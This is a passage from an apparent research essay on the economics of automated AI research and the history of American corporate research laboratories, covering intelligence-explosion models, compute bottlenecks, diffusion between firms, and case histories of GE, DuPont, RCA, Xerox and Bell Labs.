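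Chan and colleagues also work out how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes four and a half months, the recent pace. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation is optimistic because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Jones's λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time repeat some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

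The 9% and the values of r above one can both be right, because they describe different stages of automation. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1% gain in efficiency today raises research effort by about 0.6% at most, because people still do much of the work and their number doesn't grow when algorithms improve. Under full automation, the same gain would raise research effort by 1%. If r is 1.4, the strength of the loop today is at most 0.6 × 1.4, or about 0.8, and progress fades without more staff and chips. After full automation it would be 1.4. A company could therefore cross the threshold of one by automating more of the work, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate. Estimates of r still differ, and Cunningham and colleagues' value of one would put a fully automated laboratory exactly on the line between speeding up and fading.

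### What could slow the loop

The estimates of r account only for the diminishing returns that researchers have met so far. They also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but rather little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add that software may be able to take in far more existing knowledge than any person, but that it cannot change how many good ideas are left to find.

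The most disputed limit on AI that speeds up its own development is computing power for experiments. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Automated researchers would need chips for their experiments as much as people do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative price of chips and labour to estimate how easily AI companies can replace chips with labour. In their baseline version the two are strong substitutes, so many more automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their alternative version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, more labour is useless without more chips, and more chips are useless without more labour.

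In the alternative version, better algorithms do not remove the limit set by computing power. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also increase the effective size of the next frontier model, so experiments have to grow to match. According to a forum summary of their article, Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for computing power cuts the returns to roughly a third, which puts them below one. However, researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and better prediction methods would save chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think there are plausible ways round the shortage. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this, and Whitfill and Wu say their own measures of computing power and wages are limited.

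Competition between AI companies depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow with training runs. If they do, a company with excellent automated researchers but no extra chips cannot pull far ahead of its rivals, and the advantage goes to whoever can buy the most hardware. If small experiments are enough, the advantage goes to the company with the best automated researchers, which means the one that developed them first.

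Tasks that software can't do also limit the speedup. If people do a tenth of the work on a project, one step after another, then infinitely fast software can speed the project up at most tenfold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth because it assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. In its model of the whole economy, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research, and 8% is enough to double the growth rate. Automating a task in research on computer chips counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

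They think these bottlenecks matter in practice. As more AI workers are added, each contributes less, because the tasks that only people can do hold everything back. Growth can still explode if software takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this, so the result depends on a rate of automation that nobody has measured well. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each improvement in technology both raises the research output of a chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

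Even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for its training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time an improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher, and he shows that it limits how explosive growth can be. If the generation time is fixed, progress can keep accelerating forever but can never become infinite at a finite date, whereas the simplest equations with r above one imply that it does.

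*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same limit easier to calculate by using a reproduction number, an idea from the study of epidemics. The number measures how much further improvement each improvement produces through better research, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, an initial gain can multiply by at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, however many researchers the company has. Companies can shorten the cycle by continuing to train an existing model instead of starting a new one, though it is unclear by how much.

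Research can't be fully divided into pieces that people or machines can do at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test one possible improvement before starting the next round. He argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and combining their work. If those tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation raises the growth rate once, without continued acceleration.

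Copies of a model share code and results easily, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when machines replace people. But copies also share blind spots. He suspects that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and seeing when adding more agents stops helping.

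### Several firms at once

Burtsev's reproduction number also applies to groups of firms. Two companies that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 would see their gains fade if they worked in isolation. But if each improvement at one company also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other, through published papers, shared software, or staff who change jobs, then each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements across the pair, and their progress accelerates. If it produces only 0.2 of an improvement at the other company, the total is 0.9 and progress fades.

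A company that stops its ideas from leaking keeps its lead over the others, but it also breaks a feedback loop that its own research may depend on. Burtsev simulates three arrangements, each with three firms or blocs. All the parameters are illustrative, including the points on his scale that represent artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across economically and scientifically important tasks, and, higher up, superintelligence.

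| Scenario | Research effort | Cycle length (years) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, weak exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed-laboratory scenario, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the other two laboratories start below 1. The three drift apart gradually as small differences add up over many cycles. The open ecosystem reaches superintelligence four years sooner with less research effort, although none of its members could accelerate alone. The dates mean little because Burtsev calibrated the timeline to expert surveys that put AGI around 2050. The comparison between the scenarios also depends on how much exchange he assumed in the open case, so it shows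 that openness could speed up the field, not that it would.

His model also limits how far any firm can pull ahead. All the firms approach the same ceiling, so the leader slows down first and the others eventually narrow the gap. A major scientific breakthrough would raise the ceiling and start the process again.

### A constant lag and a widening gap

Suppose two companies follow the equation for full automation, have the same fixed stock of chips and learn nothing from each other. If one starts four months after the other, it reaches every level of efficiency four months later. But if progress speeds up, the leader gets further in four months than it used to, so the gap in capability widens.

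If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, a follower four months behind is missing a third of a year's progress, and its algorithms are less efficient by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If the pace of progress doubles, the factor is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. If the pace rises tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the factor is 10^(10/3), or about 2,150. The table shows the same calculation for the lower estimate of threefold growth a year.

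| Pace of progress | Gap if efficiency now triples each year | Gap if efficiency now rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Ten times as fast | 39 times | about 2,150 times |

A model that takes 2,150 times less computing power to train isn't 2,150 times more able. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the three gaps in the right-hand column equal about 5, 10 and 50 points on Epoch's index. For scale, they put the gain between early 2025 and Opus 4.8 at 16 points, though nobody knows whether the relationship between training efficiency and index points holds for a gap as large as 50. A tenfold speed-up is also near the top of what modellers expect. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think progress averaged over a year could easily be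 more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a new paradigm.

Even so, describing a race in months can be misleading. A follower four months behind would have to cut its lag to about 12 days to stay within a factor of 2.2 of a leader moving ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in technical skill could therefore turn into large differences in power, and Ord thinks faster self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

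Assuming equal chips favors the follower. With λ at 1, a follower with half the leader's computing power takes twice as long over every step, so its lag also grows when measured in time. A leader whose better models bring in more revenue can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower loop through the wider economy in their fullest model.

### What would change the lag

Real followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, though the mechanism would be the same for two firms. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's early progress. Because diffusion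 shrinks as the gap closes, the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

If the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at the size where diffusion exactly offsets the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader moves ten times as fast, the gap becomes about ten times as wide, or wider if the follower's own research hasn't sped up too. The lag in time stays roughly the same, because the leader covers the wider gap ten times as fast. A model without any learning between firms and a model that depends on it therefore both lead to a steady lag and a widening gap. The gap would stay the same only if diffusion sped up as much as research did. Gan chose his numbers to fit a scenario, and nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion.

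Several things now speed up the spread of knowledge between AI companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier companies that invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers. It reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Released models also spread knowledge. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the skills where they trail the best rival, and that a gap ten points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this improvement would happen without any learning from rivals, because a model that scored badly by chance tends to do better next time. Public rankings also can't include models that companies keep to themselves.

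Automating research would make it harder for knowledge to spread through employees who change firms. Trammell points out that AI systems that do research presumably won't be tempted to leave a laboratory and start a competitor. If machines did most of the research, fewer people would know the methods, and each person who left would probably take less knowledge with them. Keeping a new model for internal use has a similar effect, because rivals can't use the model to study it.

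Aghion, Jones and Jones saw the opposite possibility, that AI might make imitation nearly automatic by taking over reverse engineering. A follower that can't hire the leader's staff could still use its own AI agents to work out how a released model was built. As in the inverted U relationship between competition and innovation, a little more imitation would spur innovation, but instant copying would discourage it. Followers would also need to afford the machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones expected countries too poor to buy them to fall further behind, and a small company without a large computing budget is in much the same position.

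Creative destruction could also slow the loop. In one of their models, each innovation needs a step that machines can do, followed by a step that needs people. As the machines get faster, new products replace old ones sooner, so a firm has less time to earn back what it paid its human researchers. In the extreme case, the reward for the human step falls to zero and growth tapers off. This objection applies only while some step still needs people, so it fits a company whose agents run the experiments while people choose the problems better than it fits the fully automated laboratory that Chan and colleagues consider.

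They also guessed that firms afraid of instant imitation would switch from patents to trade secrets, because a patent has to describe the invention. Patent records would then miss a growing share of what the most automated firms invent.

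## Patent and career records of American inventors since 1870

Secrecy may make patents a poor guide to automated research, but they are among the best records of the last time firms brought invention in-house. In 1900 American manufacturers had about a hundred research laboratories, and possibly far fewer, because the estimate relies on founding dates that companies reported decades later. By 1946 they had more than 2,300, according to *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (Mowery 1995), and the number of scientists and engineers working in them had grown from under 3,000 in 1921 to almost 46,000. Schumpeter published his prediction near the end of that growth. Economic historians have since traced the careers of inventors from the period and checked whether firms with laboratories outlasted firms without them.

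### Inventors who lived by selling patents

American patents went only to individuals, so a company that wanted to own one had to persuade the inventor to assign it, or transfer ownership. The Patent Office's yearly reports named the new owner if the transfer happened before the patent was issued. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, used these reports to test Schumpeter's prediction.

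The researchers started with about 6,600 patents, drawn at random from 1870–71, 1890–91 and 1910–11. From these they picked the 561 inventors whose surnames began with B and collected every patent they received in the 25 years before and after the sampled one, 6,057 in all. Because the researchers sampled patents rather than people, prolific inventors were more likely to be included. They also studied 249 "great inventors", born between 1820 and 1885, whose work had earned them an entry in the *Dictionary of American Biography*. For this group, they had life histories and about a fifth of each person's patents.

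For much of the nineteenth century, an inventor could make a living without working for a manufacturer or becoming one. From 1836, trained examiners checked that an invention was new before granting a patent, so buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. Patent rights were soon traded three to six times as often as new patents were granted. At first inventors mostly sold local rights. Thomas Blanchard, who invented a lathe for carving gunstocks, made stocks for the Boston market himself and leased the machine to gunmakers elsewhere. Railways then created national markets, and manufacturers wanted exclusive rights for the whole country. Patent agents and lawyers, who knew both inventors and manufacturers, brought them together. In the early 1870s, 47% of the sales they handled were made before the patent was issued, compared with 9% of the sales that inventors and buyers arranged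 themselves.

Patents largely solved the problem Arrow described with selling ideas, and the market for patents allowed inventors to specialise. People with ten or more patents over their careers received under 5% of all patents in the early nineteenth century and 36% in 1890–91. Many of them sold to several buyers. Among the B inventors, 51 dealt with at least four buyers, and they held more than a third of the group's patents.

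A wagon company in upstate New York gave Elmer Sperry money and a workshop in 1880, and three years later its officers and some Chicago investors founded an electric lighting company around him. He hated running it, and in five years there he applied for 19 patents, half his usual rate. Afterwards he sold many of his inventions to other firms and founded several more companies, handing over the management as soon as he could and staying on as a technical consultant. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff call inventors like him entrepreneurs. By Schumpeter's definition, Sperry was an entrepreneur when he was founding a company, but an inventor who only sold patents was not, because he left the entrepreneur's work to the buyer.

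### Employees in the East, owners in the Midwest

Inventors found it harder to stay independent after 1890. New England's annual patents per million people fell from 772 in 1890–91 to 534 in 1910–11, and fewer inventors sold to several buyers. Formal training also began to matter. People who had studied engineering, science or medicine at college received about 10% of the patents granted to great inventors born between 1820 and 1845, and around 60% of those granted to great inventors born after 1865.

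Prolific inventors in the 1870–71 sample received about a third of their patents in the first five years of their careers. Those in the 1910–11 sample received only about 15% in the first five years and nearly 60% after the fifteenth. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff infer that invention had come to need more capital, and that inventors had to prove themselves before anyone would supply it.

To find out who supplied it, they sorted the companies that received patents into two kinds. If a company had the same name as the inventor, they assumed the inventor was one of its owners. If it was large enough to appear in the investors' manuals, or had a listed research laboratory, they assumed the inventor was an employee. The table gives the percentage of each group's patents that went to each kind of company.

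| Group of inventors | Company with the inventor's name | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| B inventors with ten or more patents, 1870–71 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| B inventors with ten or more patents, 1890–91 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| B inventors with ten or more patents, 1910–11 | 23.5 | 14.1 |
| All B inventors, Middle Atlantic states, 1910–11 | 2.7 | 22.1 |
| All B inventors, Midwest, 1910–11 | 31.4 | 4.1 |
| Great inventors born 1860–85, Middle Atlantic states | 13.3 | 30.5 |
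| Great inventors born 1860–85, Midwest | 25.6 | 26.5 |

Both columns rise steeply, so productive inventors were attaching themselves to firms, as Schumpeter expected. Around New York and Philadelphia they mostly joined large companies as employees, while in the Midwest (Ohio and its neighbours) the B inventors were far more likely to own the business. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff suspect that finance explains the difference. Large companies near New York could draw on the national capital market, while Cleveland had local investors who backed new technical firms, much as Silicon Valley did later.

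The study overstates the contrast. Midwestern great inventors assigned about as many patents to large companies as to their own. The 31.4% figure is a share of 1,050 patents held by only 80 people, so a few very prolific owners could account for much of it. The study also relied on company names, without payroll records, to decide who was an employee.

Still, a beginner with a degree could get a job in a research laboratory, while starting a company usually required a record of success. Prolific inventors in the 1910–11 sample assigned 12% of their patents from the first five years to large companies and barely 1% to companies with their own name. After fifteen years, almost 33% went to companies with their own name. If AI follows the same pattern, young researchers will own their work only where someone other than the largest companies is willing to pay for their computing power.

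### The 1920s and the research laboratory

The samples stop just before laboratories became important. As late as 1885, the head of American Bell's patent department told his managers that employing professional inventors "never will pay commercially". *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) covers the period when laboratories became important, using half a million digitised pages of patent yearbooks. It links about 1.6 million patents to the census, which gives inventors' ages and occupations, and to surveys of industrial laboratories from 1920 onwards.

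Within a few years in the early 1920s, invention changed from a craft into a profession. The share of patents granted to teams, which had been flat or falling for decades, began to climb, and firms accounted for almost all of the increase. Inventors who had often teamed up with relatives now worked with colleagues who had similar training. In the 1940s, engineers made up 0.7% of the workforce but received 25% of patents. By then, firms with known laboratories produced over 40% of team patents.

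Hartog and colleagues also asked whether laboratories produced anything new. They counted a patent as novel if it was the first to combine a particular set of broad technology classes, as 5.4% of patents did between 1856 and 1945. Teams in firms with laboratories were 3.3 percentage points more likely to produce a novel patent than non-engineers working alone outside any firm. Independent teams did no better than these lone inventors. Engineers did somewhat better everywhere, so the laboratories' particular advantage was apparently that they helped specialists work together, rather than that they employed engineers.

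The early laboratories were good at unfamiliar combinations, which is some evidence against the claim that firms concentrate research by making it routine. It supports Langlois's view that specialisation, not calculation, lay behind organised research. But this is a correlation, and firms with laboratories may have chosen the fields where new combinations were easiest to find. Even so, the laboratories' advantage shrank by only about a third when Hartog and colleagues allowed for changes within six broad fields.

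Throughout these years, firms could buy routine research from independent laboratories, which Mowery found mostly did simple jobs such as testing materials and avoided open-ended projects. These laboratories' share of research staff still fell, from 15.2% in 1921 to 6.9% in 1946. In the 1930s, more than 40% of the clients of two of the largest independent laboratories already had their own laboratories, because a firm needed some expertise to choose a contractor and use the results.

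Independent inventors remained important during this change. Hintz found in *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* that individuals received more patents than companies until the early 1930s and nearly half of the total through the 1950s. Nicholas (2010) found in *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930* that independents received over half of American patents by 1930. They received more than three times as many as firms with research laboratories, so those firms received less than about a fifth. He used later citations to judge quality and concluded that independents supplied many good inventions, particularly near large cities.

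Large firms were among independent inventors' customers. Samuel Ruben, whose work led to Duracell batteries, licensed his patents to the P.R. Mallory Company and advised it as a consultant, while Mallory also built up its own laboratories. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* also cites Chester Carlson's photocopier as an independent invention, and describes how individual inventors faded from public view as people came to associate new technology with corporate brands. Mowery found that Du Pont, too, got many of its main products from outside before 1940 and then developed them. Corporate laboratories also watched for inventions that their companies could buy.

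Schumpeter was right by 1942 about the direction of change, but it had not yet gone as far as he described. The United States was still some way from concentration in the sense of a few organisations doing most of the inventing.

### What a patent count leaves out

All these figures use the patent as the unit of invention, but many patents were worth almost nothing, and some valuable inventions were never patented. Citations and novelty scores only partly correct for this, since a new combination of patent classes may also be useless.

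Ruben's battery patents name him but not the people at Mallory who brought the batteries to market. If large firms did little of the inventing but most of the developing and selling, patents would make innovation look more widely spread than it was. Du Pont's purchases suggest this sometimes happened.

Ownership is also hard to determine from the records. An employee who transferred a patent after it was issued looks like an independent inventor, so counts based on ownership at issue can overstate the number of independent inventors. Some patents probably leave out members of a team. Hartog and colleagues could match only 2,504 of 7,990 laboratories to patent owners, so some large firms with laboratories must appear in their data as having none.

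The fall in patents per person is harder to interpret, because the record fits more than one explanation. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff take the fall to show that fewer people could succeed as inventors. But a laboratory that relied on secrecy or worked on larger problems would also have produced fewer patents for the same effort.

### Whether laboratories protected their owners

Counts of research staff avoid some of these problems, though they measure effort rather than results. Mowery's *Industrial Research and Firm Size, Survival, and Growth in American Manufacturing, 1921–1946* (1983) used them for the most direct historical test of whether in-house research entrenches a firm. It combined laboratory surveys with lists of the 200 largest American manufacturers in 1921, 1933 and 1946.

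The 200 largest manufacturing firms employed between 44% and 50% of all research staff in manufacturing, but by 1946 they also held about half of its assets. Large firms did no more research relative to their size than small ones, though the comparison included only small firms that had laboratories. Firms that employed more researchers were significantly more likely to stay among the 200 largest. Between 1933 and 1946 they also grew faster, whether they were large or small.

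Research also helped newcomers, at least in the later period. The table compares averages for the firms that joined the top 200 with averages for the members that stayed and had laboratories.

| Firms | Assets ($ million) | Research staff | Staff per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the top 200 by 1933 | 55.7 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Stayed from 1921 to 1933 | 155 | 71 | 0.46 |
| Joined the top 200 by 1946 | 118 | 101 | 0.86 |
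| Stayed from 1933 to 1946 | 250 | 135 | 0.55 |

As of 1933, firms could still enter the top 200 while doing little research. Those that entered over the next 13 years did 50% more research for their size than the firms already there. A laboratory therefore protected a large firm mainly against rivals without one.

The protection also seems to have worn off. Mowery found that a firm's research in 1921 did not help explain its growth after 1933. Firms apparently got most of the gain in growth within 13 years, so an incumbent had to keep spending on research. Mowery could not rule out that growth also led firms to hire researchers, and wartime contracts make the last few years harder to interpret.

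In the 1995 chapter, Mowery notes that turnover in the ranks of the largest manufacturers fell as in-house research grew. He suggests that research may have helped the same firms stay dominant in some industries, but warns that market structure and research spending influence each other. Antitrust law probably contributed by discouraging mergers between competitors and so pushing firms to grow through new products.

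*The Changing Direction of Research and Development Employment Among Firms* (Worley, 1962) lists the 100 companies with the most research staff in 1927, 1938, 1950 and 1955. On average, 3.6% of the companies dropped off the list each year. The list of the 100 largest industrial firms lost only about 2% a year between 1929 and 1948, so it was easier to become a leader in research than to become one of the largest firms.

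Most of the turnover, however, was at the bottom of the lists. The 44 companies that dropped out after 1927 because they had not grown fast enough employed only 13% of the leaders' staff. Only 29 companies appeared in all four lists, but they employed 52% of the staff in the four combined. Concentration still fell between 1927 and 1955. The ten biggest research employers' share of the top hundred's staff fell from 64% to 40%, and the share of those 29 companies fell from 70% to 48%.

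Worley attributed the change mostly to government money. Of the 50 biggest research employers in 1955, 21 had not been among the hundred leaders in 1938, and 19 of those 21 did substantial defence research. He also concluded that a firm's industry mattered more than its size to how much research it did. Chemical and electrical companies did a lot of research and steel companies did little, however large they were. Cohen, Levin and Mowery similarly found that research spending first rose and then fell as industries became more concentrated, but that this pattern weakened sharply when they allowed for differences between industries.

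The leading AI companies are all in one research-intensive industry, so a laboratory gives none of them the advantage it gave a manufacturer whose competitors did no research. Their position may depend more on whether automated research gives lasting returns. Mowery's results suggest that ordinary research did not, but the laboratories of the 1920s could not use their inventions to do the next round of research the way AI companies hope to.

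### After the corporate laboratory

Large managerial firms became more dominant after 1945, and the number of laboratories kept growing. The federal government paid for more than half of American research and development from 1953 to 1978, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System, 1880-1990*. Much of this was for defence. Military buyers placed large early orders for transistors and integrated circuits, which lowered costs and opened civilian markets. Small new firms also became important in bringing information technology to market. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff raise the possibility that large laboratories had earlier prospered partly because the Depression and the regulation that followed damaged local venture finance, cutting off their competitors' funding.

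Hartog and colleagues found that after 1945 teams working for firms lost much of their lead in producing new combinations, and by the last quarter of the century they were doing worse than independent teams. The researchers had no data on laboratories for those years, so the comparison mixes giant corporations with start-ups.

Arora, Belenzon, Patacconi and Suh described the wider change in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020). Large companies withdrew from science and concentrated on development, leaving research to universities. They doubt that universities and small firms can fully replace the old corporate laboratories, which brought together several disciplines and had the scale to solve large technical problems. They also suspect that the rise and decline of these laboratories help explain why American productivity growth sped up and later slowed.

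Venture capital, which is investment in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership, came to fund part of American innovation. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner studied twenty industries over three decades in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000). Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital was less than 3% of what industry spent on research, but they estimated that it may have been responsible for 8% of industrial innovations. To check that investors were not just following good ideas, they used a 1979 policy change that suddenly increased the money available to venture funds. They measured innovation by patents, so the estimate depends on start-ups and large firms patenting for similar reasons.

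Langlois, in *The Vanishing Hand* (2003), argued that the large integrated company had been a temporary stage in economic history. The title is a reply to the historian Alfred Chandler, who had called corporate management a "visible hand". Langlois thought that managers had needed to coordinate everything themselves when markets were thin and efficient factories were enormous. As markets grew and the efficient scale of production fell, specialised firms could buy from one another instead. On this account, Schumpeter mistook a temporary condition for a trend, and integrated firms would regain their advantage if the cheapest way to make something again required a huge plant or a huge data centre.

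Inventors have been moving back to large companies since about 2000. In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag tracked the employment of more than 760,000 American inventors and found them increasingly concentrated in large incumbents and less likely to work for young firms or start their own. Inventors hired by incumbents earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms but produced 6% to 11% less innovation.

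In their explanation, an incumbent pays well to keep an inventor away from potential rivals, then leaves the inventor's ideas unused because they would replace products it already sells. This combines the replacement effect with the motive for pre-emption that Gilbert and Newbery described. Talent can therefore become more concentrated while producing less invention. But measured innovation would also fall if large companies kept more of their inventors' work secret.

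## Case histories and court-ordered openings of corporate laboratories

It is hard to tell from patent totals whether a company kept what its researchers invented. Histories of individual laboratories are more useful, as are the few cases in which the American government forced a company to open its research to outsiders and economists could measure what the outsiders did next.

An invention can leave a firm in several ways. An employee takes it to another company or starts one. The firm sells a licence, or its researchers publish. A competitor studies the product or the patent and finds another way to get the same result. A court orders the firm to share it. A firm can try to keep an invention through patents or secrecy. It can also rely on complementary assets, such as the factories, sales staff and customers needed to make money from it.

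### General Electric and DuPont

General Electric opened its research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, on 15 December 1900. Competitors were bringing out better lamps, and according to the reference publisher EBSCO, the company set up the laboratory to defend itself.

On its own, Thomas Edison's lamp patent gave little protection. It covered a carbon filament, and competitors could learn from the published patent what to avoid. Katznelson and Howells traced how rivals designed lamps outside its claims. Some of these designs prepared the way for the material that later replaced carbon, and others became starting points in new fields. Katznelson and Howells also dispute the view that the patent gave General Electric its dominant position.

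General Electric's research laboratory supplied a series of improvements. Around 1908 William Coolidge found a way to make brittle tungsten into wire that could bend. Edison Tech Center's *General Electric Research Lab History* credits this with keeping the company first in lamps for a hundred years, but a patent lasted only 17 years, so something else must have helped. Part of it was licensing, which let Westinghouse and a group of smaller firms make lamps under General Electric's patents, but only in limited quantities. In *United States v. General Electric*, a federal court ruled in 1949 that the company had monopolised the lamp industry, after examining its licences, profits and power to exclude competitors.

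This strategy worked best in certain fields. General Electric had strong patents on its lamps, X-ray tubes and electronics, but according to Physics Today (1984), patents mattered much less in the fields that grew fastest after the war, such as computers, jet engines and atomic power.

After the First World War, the chemical company DuPont tried to work out for itself how to make dyes. According to Graham (2017), in *When the Corporation Almost Displaced the Entrepreneur*, it ended up bringing German and English dye chemists to America with their families, at great expense. The standard history of DuPont's research is David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith's *Science and Corporate Strategy*. Reynolds, in *Where Science, Technology, And Profit Motive Meet*, considered it the first detailed scholarly study of a major American industrial research programme.

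In 1928 DuPont hired the chemist Wallace Carothers to lead basic research on very large molecules. His group made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, in 1930 and nylon in 1935. Neoprene started from acetylene chemistry developed outside the company by Julius Nieuwland, a priest at the University of Notre Dame, whose patent rights DuPont bought.

DuPont let Carothers publish many papers on how long molecules form, so the science behind nylon became public early. The company kept control of the fibre itself for longer. It owned the patents, already sold rayon to textile mills and could afford to build plants for the raw materials, and it had nylon stockings on sale across the United States by 1940. Paul Schlack of the German company IG Farben made a very similar fibre from a different raw material in 1938, but DuPont remained the only American producer until 1951, when it licensed a second company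 under pressure from antitrust officials.

Lenfle and Le Masson (2025) studied research at General Electric, AT&T and DuPont between 1902 and 1948 in *Back to the future of industrial research*. They attribute its success to close two-way links among the laboratory, company strategy, new products and the scientific community, which fits the history of nylon at DuPont. But they chose successful laboratories, so we can't tell whether less successful ones had the same links.

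### RCA and Xerox

RCA, for decades the leading American consumer electronics company, chose to license its technology to other firms. It held a pool of radio patents from General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T and others, and licensed them only as a package. The royalties supported a research laboratory near Princeton, which RCA opened in 1942. When the Justice Department brought antitrust charges in the 1950s, RCA stopped selling package licenses to American firms and sold them to Japanese firms instead.

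Graham, who studied RCA from the inside, thinks this licensing income changed the laboratory's work. Researchers had a reason to favour designs that used as much patented RCA technology as possible, whether or not the factories could make them or customers wanted them. RCA also stayed out of foreign consumer markets to avoid competing with its licensees. Its last big project, a video player called VideoDisc, failed in the early 1980s against a recorder from two Japanese companies. RCA's own marketing had helped to make that recorder a success. General Electric took over RCA soon afterwards.

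Xerox, the photocopier company, unintentionally lost inventions to other companies. In 1970 it opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, far from its main laboratory in New York State. Over the next decade PARC's researchers built a computer controlled through pictures on a screen, the laser printer, the Ethernet cable for linking computers, and an easy-to-use word processor. Steve Jobs visited in 1979 and used many of the ideas in Apple's products. Charles Simonyi, a PARC developer, moved to Microsoft and developed its Office programs. Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent Ethernet, left in 1979 and founded a company, 3Com, to sell network equipment.

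Xerox failed to capitalise on its work in personal computing, but it sold the laser printer with great success from 1977. Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (2020) is therefore only partly right to repeat the usual verdict that Xerox did not capitalise on these inventions. A laser printer works much like a copier, and Xerox already had the salespeople, repair staff and office customers for it. Xerox also tried to sell a computer, the Star of 1981, but each workstation cost more than $16,000. Whether Xerox kept or lost an invention depended mostly on whether it already had a business that could use it. Some of what left Xerox had originally come from outside, because PARC had hired many of its researchers from a publicly funded project that had pioneered the computer mouse.

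Graham adds that after the war, executives gave central laboratories money, status and their own campuses. This made it harder to hand inventions over, because engineers in the product divisions resented being told what to make. RCA's engineers called it "turning pearls into necklaces". Xerox and RCA both expected the laboratory to do the job of an entrepreneurial chief executive. In Schumpeter's terms, they had plenty of inventors but no entrepreneur. Both cases count against Schumpeter's prediction, because companies that brought invention in-house still needed someone to force a new product through.

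### The transistor

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and then taught other companies to make it. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, which previously took bulky vacuum tubes that often burned out. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes a nine-day symposium that Bell held in April 1952 for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies, covering manufacturing methods as well as theory. More than 30 firms then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell also published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

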